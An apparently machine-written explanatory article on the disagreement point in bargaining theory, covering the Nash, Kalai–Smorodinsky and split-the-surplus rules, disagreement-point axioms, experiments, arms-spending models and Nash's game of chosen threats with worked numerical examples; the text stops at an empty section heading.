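# Disagreement points and threats in bargaining-based aggregation

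## The bargaining problem and its disagreement point

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. A union and an employer face one when they negotiate wages, as do two governments negotiating a tariff. Game theorists describe the problem by the outcomes the parties could reach together and the outcome that follows if they fail to agree, which is called the disagreement point. The disagreement point matters even when the parties do agree, because most theories of bargaining measure each party's gain relative to it, so changing it can change the deal.

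The modern theory begins with the mathematician John Nash. Game theorists already knew what a two-person game is worth to each player when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked the same question about situations in which both can gain, and answered it with a rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that such a rule can serve as a description of where rational negotiators end up, as Nash intended, or as an arbitrator's recommendation. In the second use, bargaining theory becomes a method of aggregation, a way to turn several people's preferences into one choice.

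### Utility and its arbitrary scale

Nash measured what each party wants with the kind of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which is based on preferences over lotteries. Suppose Ann prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to staying home. We can assign home a utility of 0 and Rome a utility of 1. If Ann is indifferent between Paris for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of staying home, Paris has utility 0.7. As long as Ann's preferences over lotteries are consistent in a few basic ways (for example, Ann never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), these utilities account for all of Ann's choices, and the utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

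The choice of 0 for home and 1 for Rome was arbitrary. If home were 50 and Rome 250, Paris would be 190, and Ann would make the same choices. In general, if a function u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, Ann's and Ben's choices alone cannot establish that Ann gains more than Ben from some outcome. Comparing their gains requires a further assumption.

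### The feasible set, the frontier and the fallback

With two parties, each outcome is a point on a graph, with party 1's utility on one axis and party 2's on the other. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach together, including by lottery. Lotteries add the points between outcomes. If a couple tosses a coin to choose between the park and the cinema, the toss lies halfway between the points for those two outcomes. The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of the set, where neither party can gain without the other losing.

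The disagreement point, d = (d1, d2), gives the utilities the parties get, or are assumed to get, if they reach no agreement. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff the candidate will charge during accession. If they fail, the candidate keeps its old tariff and stays outside the union. Either side can bring about d alone by refusing to agree, while every other outcome needs the consent of both. This is the argument for individual rationality, the property that no party ends up below its disagreement payoff.

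In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money but can swap belongings. Suppose Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. In return, Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Other swaps would be better for Bill or better for Jack, and if they do not trade, both gain 0. The problem is to decide which swap they should make.

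### Three rules for choosing an agreement

The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, (x1 − d1)(x2 − d2), where x1 and x2 are the utilities that the agreement gives them. In the barter example it selects the swap just described, with a product of 60. Nash derived the rule from four conditions:

- The parties never settle on an outcome if another would make both better off.
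- A change in the zero or the unit of anyone's utility makes no difference to the agreement.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- If the parties would choose some outcome from a large set, they still choose it from a smaller set that contains it (the "independence of irrelevant alternatives").

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that d is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have coordinates that add up to more than 2, because if one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side on the line x1 + x2 = 2. The first and third conditions make (1, 1) the solution for that square, and by the fourth condition it is also the solution for the original set.

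The fourth condition is the controversial one. The smaller set may have lost the options that favoured one party, and it is not obvious that this party should still get as much. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Luce and Raiffa criticised the condition on these grounds in 1957 and that Nash himself had expressed misgivings about it in 1953. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the best-known alternative, drops this condition and gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain without pushing the other below d.

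The split-the-surplus rule gives each party the same gain over the disagreement point. Kıbrıs and others call it the egalitarian rule.

Bill could gain at most 18, and Jack at most 8.5, without leaving the other worse off than before. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 62% of that maximum, or 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. The split-the-surplus rule gives them 6.75 each. The three rules differ only in who gets the knife. Bill gets it under the Nash solution, while Jack keeps it with a probability of about 14% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 87.5% under the split-the-surplus rule. This fits a remark in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) that the Nash solution tends to react more strongly when one party has an advantage.

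Doubling all of Jack's utility numbers doesn't change his preferences, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay the same. But under the split-the-surplus rule, Jack's chance of keeping the knife falls from 7 in 8 to 1 in 5, because the rule equates the two men's numbers and Jack's are now larger. The rule makes sense only if there is some reason to think a unit of Bill's utility is worth the same as a unit of Jack's.

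All three rules use d, but an arbitrator who maximises the sum of the parties' utilities can ignore it. Doing so sometimes leaves a party worse off than it would have been without an agreement.

### Dividing 100 dollars

Money often serves as the common unit. Economists call utility transferable when the parties can pay each other and value money linearly. A dollar is then worth the same to the person who gives it and the person who gets it, so utilities can be added, and the Nash solution coincides with the split-the-surplus rule.

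Suppose two people with such utilities can divide 100 dollars if they agree on how. If party 1 gets x, the gains over the disagreement point are x − d1 and 100 − x − d2. These always add up to 100 − d1 − d2, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

x = (100 + d1 − d2) / 2.

Party 2 gets the rest, (100 + d2 − d1) / 2. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, derives the same formula for any sum of money. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (2024) gives it as a formula for patent royalties.

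| Disagreement point (d1, d2) | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets | Each gains over its fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (20, 0) | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| (0, −20) | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| (20, 20) | 50 | 50 | 30 |

If neither party has anything to fall back on, they split the money equally. If party 1 would have 20 dollars without an agreement, it gets 60. It also gets 60 if its own fallback stays at 0 and party 2 would lose 20 dollars without an agreement. The formula depends only on the difference d1 − d2, so lowering party 2's fallback by 20 dollars helps party 1 as much as raising its own by 20.

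This symmetry causes the threat problem. Improving one's own fallback usually takes work, such as finding another buyer or another job, but worsening the other side's may take only a credible promise to do harm. If the parties then agree, party 1 gains 10 dollars by promising 20 dollars' worth of damage that it never does. Narahari calls the resulting incentive to behave antagonistically before a deal the "chilling effect". A threat here is a commitment to a fallback action that a party would not choose for its own sake, made to improve its share of the agreement.

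### Forecast, move or benchmark

How serious the threat problem is depends on what d stands for. Writers on bargaining use d as a forecast, a move or a benchmark.

Most economic applications treat d as a forecast of what would happen if the talks failed. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), for example, has each member of a group fall back on an outside option. Suppose party 1 has an offer of 20 dollars elsewhere. Putting that offer into the formula as d1 gives a 60/40 split. But party 1 would be foolish to leave a deal worth 50 for one worth 20, and party 2 knows it, so the offer arguably shouldn't affect the split. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this objection. Its strategic analysis implies that an outside offer has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would really take it, and in the experiment this prediction did well against the conventional one.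 The 60/40 split in the table is therefore the right forecast only if party 1 receives the 20 dollars whenever there is no deal, not if it merely has the option to collect them.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the proper disagreement point depends on why the parties feel pressure to settle. They studied bargainers who take turns making offers, and found that the result approaches the Nash solution as that pressure becomes negligible, provided that the economist chooses the proper disagreement point. If the pressure comes from impatience, the disagreement point should be what the parties receive while they continue to bargain. If it comes from a risk that the talks collapse, the disagreement point should be what they receive after the collapse.

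Sometimes the fallback depends on how both parties act after talks fail. One cautious forecast is the maximin value, the most that a party can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In one of Narahari's exercises, two players each choose A or B. Both get 5 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, and 2 if they choose differently. A player who picks A with probability 1/4 guarantees an average of 2.75, and no other plan guarantees as much. The game also has two stable outcomes, at 5 each and 3 each, where neither player gains by switching alone. An analyst could defend 2.75, 3 or 5 as the forecast. All three lead to the same agreement here because the players' positions are identical, but in an asymmetric game they may lead to different agreements.

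The parties may instead choose d themselves, as a move in the game. Nash's 1950 paper rules this out by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) drops that assumption and lets threats determine the fallback. A chosen threat can be far from the situation before the talks, although textbooks often call the disagreement point the "status quo". *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) separates the two in a model where the final allocation depends on both the status quo and the threat point.

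Finally, d can be a baseline, meaning a benchmark that a third party sets, whether or not it would ever come about. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), a mediator runs the process and each party faces an assigned penalty if there is no bargain, which gives everyone a reason to take part. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, considered groups that have no disagreement outcome. The rule there selects an agreement and a reference point together to maximize the product of the gains from the reference point to the agreement.

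A much simpler baseline is the random-dictator point, which gives each party's expected utility when a lottery picks one party to choose the outcome alone. Computing it requires knowing what each party likes best, but not guessing what would happen if bargaining broke down. If Bill were dictator, he would take everything, and he would gain 22 while Jack would lose 6. If Jack were dictator, he would gain 10 and Bill would lose 12. A fair coin toss between the two gives Bill an expected gain of 5 and Jack an expected gain of 2.

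de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, uses a gentler version in which the dictator must leave everyone else with at least their disagreement payoff. For Bill and Jack this gives gains of 9 and 4.25. The lottery wastes some of what the two could have had, since both would rather make Nash's swap and gain 12 and 5. De Clippel proved that, under mild conditions on the feasible set, the Nash solution always gives every party at least as much as this restrained lottery would.

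## How an agreement moves when the disagreement point moves

In the 100-dollar problem, a one-dollar change in either party's fallback shifts 50 cents from one party to the other. This is true under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and split-the-surplus rules because the frontier is a straight line. On other frontiers, the rules differ in how far the agreement moves when the disagreement point moves. The further it moves, the more reason each party has to improve its own fallback and worsen the other's.

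### A frontier with a corner

Suppose two parties can agree on any of three plans, with utilities (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), or on a lottery among them. Without an agreement, both get 0. The frontier consists of two line segments that meet in a corner at (0.7, 0.7). The problem is symmetric, so all three rules pick the corner.

Now party 1 finds a better fallback, and d moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0). The Nash solution stays at the corner, (0.7, 0.7), where the product of the gains is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A step along either line lowers the product. On the line that favors party 1, for example, party 2 loses 0.07 for every 0.03 that party 1 gains. The Nash solution moves only once party 1's fallback rises above 0.4. The split-the-surplus solution moves immediately, to (0.73, 0.63), where each party gains 0.63.

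Under a fourth rule, equal sacrifice, both parties give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs, the maximums that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) treats this rule as the opposite extreme from the split-the-surplus rule, because d affects it only indirectly, through the ideal payoffs. In the example, party 1's better fallback leaves its own ideal payoff at 1 but lowers party 2's from 1 to 0.957, since party 2 can no longer hold party 1 down to 0.

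| Rule | d = (0, 0) | d = (0.1, 0) | d = (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.75, 0.58) |
| Equal sacrifice | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.71, 0.67) | (0.76, 0.55) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.72, 0.66) | (0.80, 0.47) |
| Split the surplus | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.73, 0.63) | (0.85, 0.35) |

The Nash solution is so rigid here because the frontier bends so sharply. On a smooth frontier, at a point where the slope is −1, a small rise in d1 raises party 1's Nash payoff by 1/(2 + kg) times that rise, where g is each party's gain and k is the size of the frontier's second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends. The response is one half on a straight frontier, where k is 0, and approaches zero as the bend sharpens. Under the split-the-surplus rule, the response at such a point is one half however much the frontier bends.

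### Rewarding a better fallback

F(S, d) is the agreement that a rule picks from the feasible set S when the disagreement point is d, and F1 is party 1's utility in that agreement. Disagreement point monotonicity concerns two problems with the same S. Party 1's fallback is higher in the second problem (d1′ > d1), and party 2's is the same in both.

- The weak version requires F1(S, d′) ≥ F1(S, d). A better fallback never hurts.
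- The strict version requires F1(S, d′) > F1(S, d). A better fallback always helps.

William Thomson introduced the weak version in 1987, and Hans Peters and Eric van Damme used the strict one in 1991. The Nash solution satisfies only the weak version, as the corner shows. The split-the-surplus rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both satisfy the strict version on every frontier where one party's concession always allows the other to gain.

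*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) shows that, for two parties, the split-the-surplus rule is the only one that satisfies strict monotonicity together with four of Nash's conditions. These are efficiency, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the condition that the zero of each party's utility makes no difference. Nash's condition that the unit of each party's utility makes no difference is dropped.

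The proof supposes that a rule meeting these conditions gives both parties the same utility x, although party 1 has the lower fallback. It then shrinks the feasible set to a symmetric one that still contains (x, x) and the disagreement point. By independence, the rule still picks (x, x). Next, the proof raises party 1's fallback to the level of party 2's. The whole problem is now symmetric, so the rule picks (x, x) again. Party 1's fallback has risen but its payoff has not, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Equal payoffs therefore require equal fallbacks. Shifting the zero of one party's utility turns any problem into one with equal payoffs, so the parties' gains must be equal in every problem.

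By the theorem, a rule that always gives a party more when its fallback improves, and that keeps Nash's other three conditions, has to compare the size of one party's utility unit with the other's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this comparison only by giving up independence. The theorem fails if weak monotonicity replaces strict monotonicity, because the Nash solution then also meets all the conditions.

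With two parties on the frontier, one can gain only if the other loses. With three or more, a rule could raise one party's payoff at the expense of a bystander, so Rachmilevitch needs a further condition, for example that nobody benefits when someone else's fallback improves. Monotonicity also depends on everyone having a veto. A summary from the University of Nottingham describes theory and experiments on groups that can decide without unanimity. A member with a high fallback has to be offered more to agree, so the others tend to leave that member out, and a better fallback can therefore lower a member's payoff.

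### Moving the point towards the agreement

Suppose the disagreement point moves part of the way along the straight line towards the agreement. Disagreement point convexity requires that the agreement stay put:

F(S, λd + (1 − λ)F(S, d)) = F(S, d) for every λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

In the 100-dollar problem, fallbacks of 20 and 0 lead to a split of 60 and 40. If the fallbacks move halfway to that split, to 40 and 20, the split stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the condition that such a move leaves the agreement unchanged. With d = (0.1, 0), it picks (0.718, 0.657) on the cornered frontier, but if d moves halfway to that point, it picks (0.715, 0.666).

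Dagan, Volij and Winter (2002), in *A Characterization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, gave the condition a strategic interpretation, which Rachmilevitch explains with a model of alternating offers. Two equally impatient parties take turns proposing a deal, and in equilibrium they immediately settle on some agreement a. Adding a rule that a takes effect at a certain date if they are still talking doesn't change this. But the result of never agreeing changes from the disagreement point d, where they get nothing, to a delayed version of a, which lies on the line between d and a.

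Convexity can replace the controversial independence condition in the derivation of the Nash solution. Peters and van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, did this with axioms that mainly concern changes in d. De Clippel later found that, for two parties, it is enough to require convexity and guarantee everyone at least as much as under the restrained dictator lottery. As d moves towards the agreement, the part of the frontier that still matters shrinks until it is nearly straight. On a straight frontier, the lottery's expected result lies on the frontier itself, midway between the two dictators' choices, so the rule must pick that point. The Nash solution is the only point that meets this requirement.

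Peters and van Damme also gave the first characterisation of the continuous Raiffa solution. The simpler discrete Raiffa solution takes the result of the restrained dictator lottery as a provisional agreement, makes it the new disagreement point and repeats the lottery from there. Starting at (0.1, 0) on the cornered frontier, the parties pass through (0.55, 0.48), (0.67, 0.62) and (0.70, 0.67) and reach the frontier at (0.71, 0.68). The continuous version replaces these jumps with infinitely many small steps, each in the direction of the parties' current ideal payoffs.

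A milder condition, continuity, requires only that a small change in d not make the agreement jump. It matters in practice because nobody knows a fallback exactly. Nakamura (2023), in *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality*, derives the Nash solution without assuming efficiency. The proof uses continuity, Nash's other conditions, and only the further assumption that at least one party gains something in at least one problem.

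### Settling before the fallback is known

Sometimes the parties do not know what will happen if talks fail, perhaps because a court has yet to rule. They can settle now on the basis of the expected fallback, or wait for the ruling and settle then. Disagreement point concavity requires that no party should do better by waiting:

F(S, λd + (1 − λ)d′) ≥ λF(S, d) + (1 − λ)F(S, d′), for each party.

The Nash solution fails this test on the cornered frontier. Let party 2's fallback be 0, and let party 1's be either 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. If they settle before learning party 1's fallback, its expected value is 0.4 and both get 0.7. If they wait until they know it, party 1 gets 0.7 or 0.9, an average of 0.8, while party 2 averages 0.47. Party 1 therefore has a reason to stall. Under the split-the-surplus rule, party 1 expects 0.82 and party 2 expects 0.42 whether they wait or not.

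Chun and Thomson proved in 1990 that only weighted versions of the split-the-surplus rule satisfy concavity and a few mild conditions. Under these rules, the parties' gains are always in a fixed ratio, such as two to one. The result assumes that the parties judge an uncertain fallback by its average. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, considered pessimists who look only at the smaller of their two possible gains. Rules that are efficient for such parties, and that ignore outcomes below the disagreement point d, follow a fixed rising path from d to the frontier. The split-the-surplus rule is one of these, and its path is a straight line along which both gains grow equally. If the parties look only at their larger possible gain, no rule is efficient.

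### How strongly people respond

*On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) shows that when an observer sees how people divided money but does not know their utility functions, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian rules fit exactly the same records if the disagreement point is always the same and equal for everyone. Experiments that vary the disagreement point are more informative about which rule people follow.

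Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) ran such an experiment in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* In each round, the experimenters drew both players' fallbacks at random, between 5% and 45% of the sum on offer. Players faced changing opponents and knew the sum and both fallbacks. Some players made one demand each, at the same time as their opponent, and received it only if the two demands added up to no more than the sum. Others could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

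Theory predicts that a one-unit change in either player's fallback moves the agreement by 0.5 units. In the demand game, the effect was about 0.2 for a player's own fallback and slightly smaller for the opponent's. With free offers, both effects were about 0.3. Overall, people responded about half as much as predicted, in both early and late rounds and at somewhat different stakes. Risk aversion cannot explain the shortfall, because the two predicted effects still add up to at least 1 in the standard cases. A simple model in which players also care about each other's payoffs can explain the main results.

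The appeal of an equal split seems to explain much of this weak response. In a follow-up study, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks by translating strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence a string, before bargaining over 10 pounds. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was worth more than half the sum, so an equal split would have left that player worse off than no agreement. Responses to the fallbacks were weakest in the demand game when neither player was in this position. They were stronger when one player was, and also when players could make offers freely. People exploited their position about as fully as theory predicts only when both conditions held.

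Participants in these experiments got their fallbacks by chance or through work. None of them deliberately worsened an opponent's fallback, and people may react differently to someone who does.

The closest tests of language-model negotiators do not measure how agreements change when the disagreement point moves. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines the effect of patience. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents accurately inferred what the other side valued but often failed to use that information, and that opening offers shaped final agreements far more than the parties' utilities did. This suggests that moving the disagreement point might also change their agreements less than theory predicts, though the experiment did not test that.

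*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) included fallback payoffs. Three representatives, all played by the same model, voted on a single offer, and each group received its fallback if anyone voted no. In 60 pairs of games, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. Each of the other 83 offers would have left some group with fewer points, and that group's representative always voted no. No representative accepted less than its group's fallback, as individual rationality requires, but the result does not show whether a higher fallback would have won a group a better deal. This protection also depended on the veto. In an earlier set of games with another model, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense, while unanimity passed two, both of which benefited everyone.

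### Paying for a better fallback

The feasible set stays fixed while d moves in the problems so far and in Nash's game of chosen threats. In practice, however, parties often spend resources on their bargaining position, for example on lawyers or armies, and they lose these resources even if they settle. Anbarci and colleagues model such spending by two sides that claim the same tract of land.

Each side also has land of its own and a stock of labour, R. It turns part of its labour into guns, G, and uses the rest with its land to produce butter. It chooses its guns before the talks, cannot undo the choice and cannot make a binding agreement to limit them. If the sides fight, party 1 wins the whole tract with a probability p that rises with its own guns and falls with the other side's. Party 1's threat payoff is

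U1 = p F(T1 + T0, R1 − G1) + (1 − p) F(T1, R1 − G1),

where T1 is its secure land, T0 the disputed tract and F now stands for the output of butter. Extra land adds less and less to output, so both sides would rather have a certain share p of the tract than fight for all of it with probability p. They therefore have something to gain from a settlement, and they divide the tract by a bargaining rule that they both expect in advance.

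More guns raise a side's threat payoff but leave less labour for butter, so the feasible set shrinks. If the two sides are identical, each gets half the tract under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much labour the sides waste on guns. Both sides arm most under the split-the-surplus rule, less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and least under equal sacrifice. Their payoffs follow the reverse order, so both sides prefer equal sacrifice.

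Under the split-the-surplus rule, an extra gun reduces the surplus that the two sides share, but only the side that built it benefits from the stronger claim. Under equal sacrifice, the gun lowers its owner's ideal payoff and helps the owner only indirectly, by also lowering the other side's. In the symmetric case, the incentive to arm under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two rules. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can look like empty rhetoric when everyone is armed, but may save resources if they make settlements less sensitive to force.

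A rule that ignored d entirely would remove this reason to arm, but it might give one side less than it expects from fighting, in which case that side would refuse the settlement. ROSE values, which a later section covers, ignore some changes in d and respond to others.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added trade to a simplified version of the model, and compared the Nash solution with the two extremes. Two countries pool whatever they have not spent on arms. They either fight for all of it or divide it and trade the different goods that they make from it. The gains from trade are larger when the goods are poorer substitutes. For an elasticity of substitution of 3, which stands for moderate gains from trade, the model gives these results:

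| How the dispute ends | Share of resources each side spends on arms | Payoff per unit of initial resources |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 31% | 0.97 |
| Nash solution | 37% | 0.90 |
| Split the surplus | 41% | 0.83 |
| War | 50% | 0.50 |

If neither side armed, each would get 1.41. The Nash solution lies between the other two rules here because this frontier is smooth and curves gently, unlike the frontier with a corner.

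The ranking changes when the gains from trade are large. When the elasticity is 2 or less, each country would rather own half the resource and trade than own all of it, and neither country arms under equal sacrifice. For elasticities between 1.5 and 2, the split-the-surplus rule has two equilibria, one with arms and one without. In the equilibrium without arms, the rule ties with equal sacrifice and beats the Nash solution, under which both countries always arm to some extent.

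The ranking can also change when the sides are asymmetric. Anbarci and colleagues simulated sides with different endowments and technologies, and found that equal sacrifice remained best for both when the sides were similar enough or the stakes high enough. When the sides were very different or the stakes were low, no rule was best for both. Neither the split-the-surplus rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was best for both in any of the simulations.

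Both models also cover only one round of bargaining, in which settling is always better than war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos point out that this need not hold over time. Countries that settle today may have to arm again for the next negotiation, whereas a country that eliminates its rival does not, so war can become the equilibrium.

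## Nash's game of chosen threats

In the arms models, a side spends resources on a stronger bargaining position even if it settles. In Nash's 1953 paper, each player instead seeks an advantage by announcing in advance what it will do if there is no deal. This threat uses no resources unless the talks fail.

### Threats first, demands second

The model starts from an ordinary game, in which two players each choose a strategy and the pair of strategies determines both payoffs, U1 and U2. The players may also sign a binding agreement to play any combination of strategies. Sechiyama, in *On the Nash Solution*, divides their negotiation into four stages:

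1. Each player commits to a threat, the strategy it will play if they fail to agree. The threat may be a lottery over several actions.
2. The players tell each other their threats.
3. Each player, without knowing the other's choice, demands a payoff.
4. If the two demands are jointly feasible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats.

The players make decisions only in stages 1 and 3. Their threats t1 and t2 fix the disagreement point, d = (U1(t1, t2), U2(t1, t2)), before they make any demands.

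The demand stage has many equilibria. If the players are dividing 100 dollars and get nothing otherwise, demands of 70 and 30 are an equilibrium, and so are demands of 20 and 80. To narrow these down, Nash supposed that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Demands just outside the feasible set succeed with some probability h, which falls quickly as they move further out. If g1 and g2 are the gains over d that the players demand, player 1 wants to maximise g1 × h and player 2 wants to maximise g2 × h. Any pair that maximises g1 × g2 × h is therefore an equilibrium. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, these pairs converge on the Nash solution. Eric van Damme explains in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) that this makes the Nash solution the only robust equilibrium of the demand stage.

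Nash derived the same result from axioms, adding two to extend the theory to chosen threats. One amounts to assuming that each player has an optimal threat, and the other requires that a player never benefit from giving up some of its strategies.

### Why the threat stage has a single value

The players choose their threats knowing that the Nash solution will follow. That solution always lies on the Pareto frontier, so their interests in the choice of threats are directly opposed, even though they may have a great deal to gain from an agreement.

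Each point on a smooth frontier is the Nash solution for every disagreement point on a line running down and to the left from it. The line's slope is the frontier's slope at that point with the sign reversed. Player 1 wants to move the disagreement point d to a line that meets the frontier further to the right, and player 2 wants to move it the other way. Player 1 may therefore choose a threat that lowers its own fallback, as long as it lowers player 2's by enough.

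A saddle point is a pair of threats that are each a best reply to the other. Sechiyama shows that one always exists. If player 2's threat is fixed, the disagreement points that player 1 can bring about form a convex set, because a lottery over threats gives the corresponding average of payoffs. Player 1's best points all lie on one line, so a lottery over best threats is also a best threat. The agreement also changes continuously with the threats. These facts meet the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a saddle point exists.

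There may be several saddle points, but they all lead to the same payoffs. Suppose (s1, s2) and (t1, t2) are both saddle points. Player 1 does at least as well with (s1, s2) as with (t1, s2), because s1 is a best reply to s2. Player 1 also does at least as well with (t1, s2) as with (t1, t2), because t2 is player 2's best reply to t1 and therefore the worst for player 1. So (s1, s2) gives player 1 at least as much as (t1, t2). Swapping the pairs gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

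Each player can guarantee itself at least its maximin value. If player 1 chooses its maximin strategy as its threat, d1 is at least player 1's maximin value, and the agreement gives player 1 at least d1.

### When the players can pay each other

With transferable utility, the result has a simple formula. Let σ be the largest joint payoff, that is, the largest value of U1 + U2. The formula for dividing 100 dollars, with σ in place of 100, gives player 1

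x1 = (σ + d1 − d2) / 2.

Threats cannot change σ, so player 1 wants the largest possible d1 − d2 and player 2 wants the smallest. In effect they play a zero-sum game in which player 1 receives U1 − U2, which Narahari calls the difference game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that this game has a value, δ. Player 1 has a threat that keeps the difference from falling below δ, and player 2 has one that keeps it from rising above δ. If both use these threats, the agreement is

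x1 = (σ + δ) / 2 and x2 = (σ − δ) / 2.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog sellers in a beach town. Every day, each seller chooses between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Seller 1 makes 3 dollars per customer and seller 2 makes 1 dollar. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

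| Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Payoffs in dollars | U1 − U2 | U1 − 3U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | (120, 40) | 80 | 0 |
| Airport | Beach | (240, 200) | 40 | −360 |
| Beach | Airport | (600, 80) | 520 | 360 |
| Beach | Beach | (300, 100) | 200 | 0 |

The largest joint payoff is σ = 600 + 80 = 680. In the difference game, seller 1 does better at the beach whatever seller 2 does, and seller 2's best reply is also the beach. The value of this game is δ = 200, so the sellers get 440 and 240 dollars. Under the agreement, seller 1 takes the beach, seller 2 takes the airport, and seller 1 pays 160 dollars to seller 2. Each gains 140 dollars over the disagreement point, (300, 100). Kalai and Kalai point out that the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all coincide when players can make such payments. The next section covers the resulting division, called the coco value.

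Both sellers would go to the beach without an agreement anyway, so neither sacrifices anything by threatening to do so. This is a coincidence. In Sechiyama's example, the optimal threats do hurt the players who make them. Two owners of mineral springs have no costs, and the price of water is 10 minus twice their total output. If each owner simply responds to the other's output, each produces 5/3 and earns about 5.56. Together they could earn 12.5. The difference between their profits is

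(10q1 − 2q1²) − (10q2 − 2q2²),

where q1 and q2 are their outputs. Each owner controls one bracket and wants to make it as large as possible, so each threatens to produce 5/2. Their combined output would then drive the price to zero and leave both with nothing. Because the owners are identical, δ is 0 and they split the 12.5 equally, just as they would if they had made no threats. But an owner who refrains from threatening does worse. If owner 2 planned to produce only 5/3 after a breakdown, owner 1's threat would raise its own share to 6.94 and cut owner 2's to 5.56.

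### When they cannot pay each other

Without payments, a dollar that one player gives up need not become a dollar for the other. The rate at which the players can trade payoffs depends on the slope of the frontier at the agreement. Positive weights w1 and w2 express this rate. On a graph, the arrow (w1, w2) is perpendicular to the frontier at the agreement x. Together, the weights, the threats and the agreement must satisfy three conditions:

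- The agreement x gives the largest value of w1U1 + w2U2 in the feasible set.
- The weighted gains are equal: w1(x1 − d1) = w2(x2 − d2).
- Player 1's threat maximises w1U1 − w2U2 against player 2's threat, and player 2's threat minimises it against player 1's.

The first two conditions mean that x is the Nash solution for d. Narahari presents this solution as reconciling two principles, equal gains and the greatest total. The principles usually lead to different agreements, but there is always a pair of weights on the players' utilities for which both lead to the Nash solution. The third condition replaces U1 − U2 with a weighted difference. The weights depend on the agreement, the agreement depends on the threats, and the best threats depend on the weights, so in general all three must be found together. When the players can make payments to each other, the frontier has a slope of −1 everywhere,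 and both weights equal 1.

For the hot-dog sellers, the frontier without payments is the straight line from (240, 200) to (600, 80). Along this line, seller 1 gains 3 dollars for every dollar seller 2 loses, so the weights are 1 and 3. The last column of the table gives the weighted difference. The beach is again the best threat for both, and the value is now 0. The largest weighted total is 600 + 3 × 80 = 840. Each seller's weighted payoff is half of this, 420, so seller 1 gets 420 dollars and seller 2 gets 140. They can achieve this by tossing a fair coin each day to decide who gets the beach.

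Payments would raise seller 1's income by only 20 dollars, from 420 to 440, but seller 2's by 100. Without payments, seller 2 can profit from an agreement only by taking the beach from seller 1, who earns three times as much there. The split-the-surplus rule, which ignores this three-to-one exchange rate, would give the sellers 360 and 160 dollars.

### Carrying out a threat after talks fail

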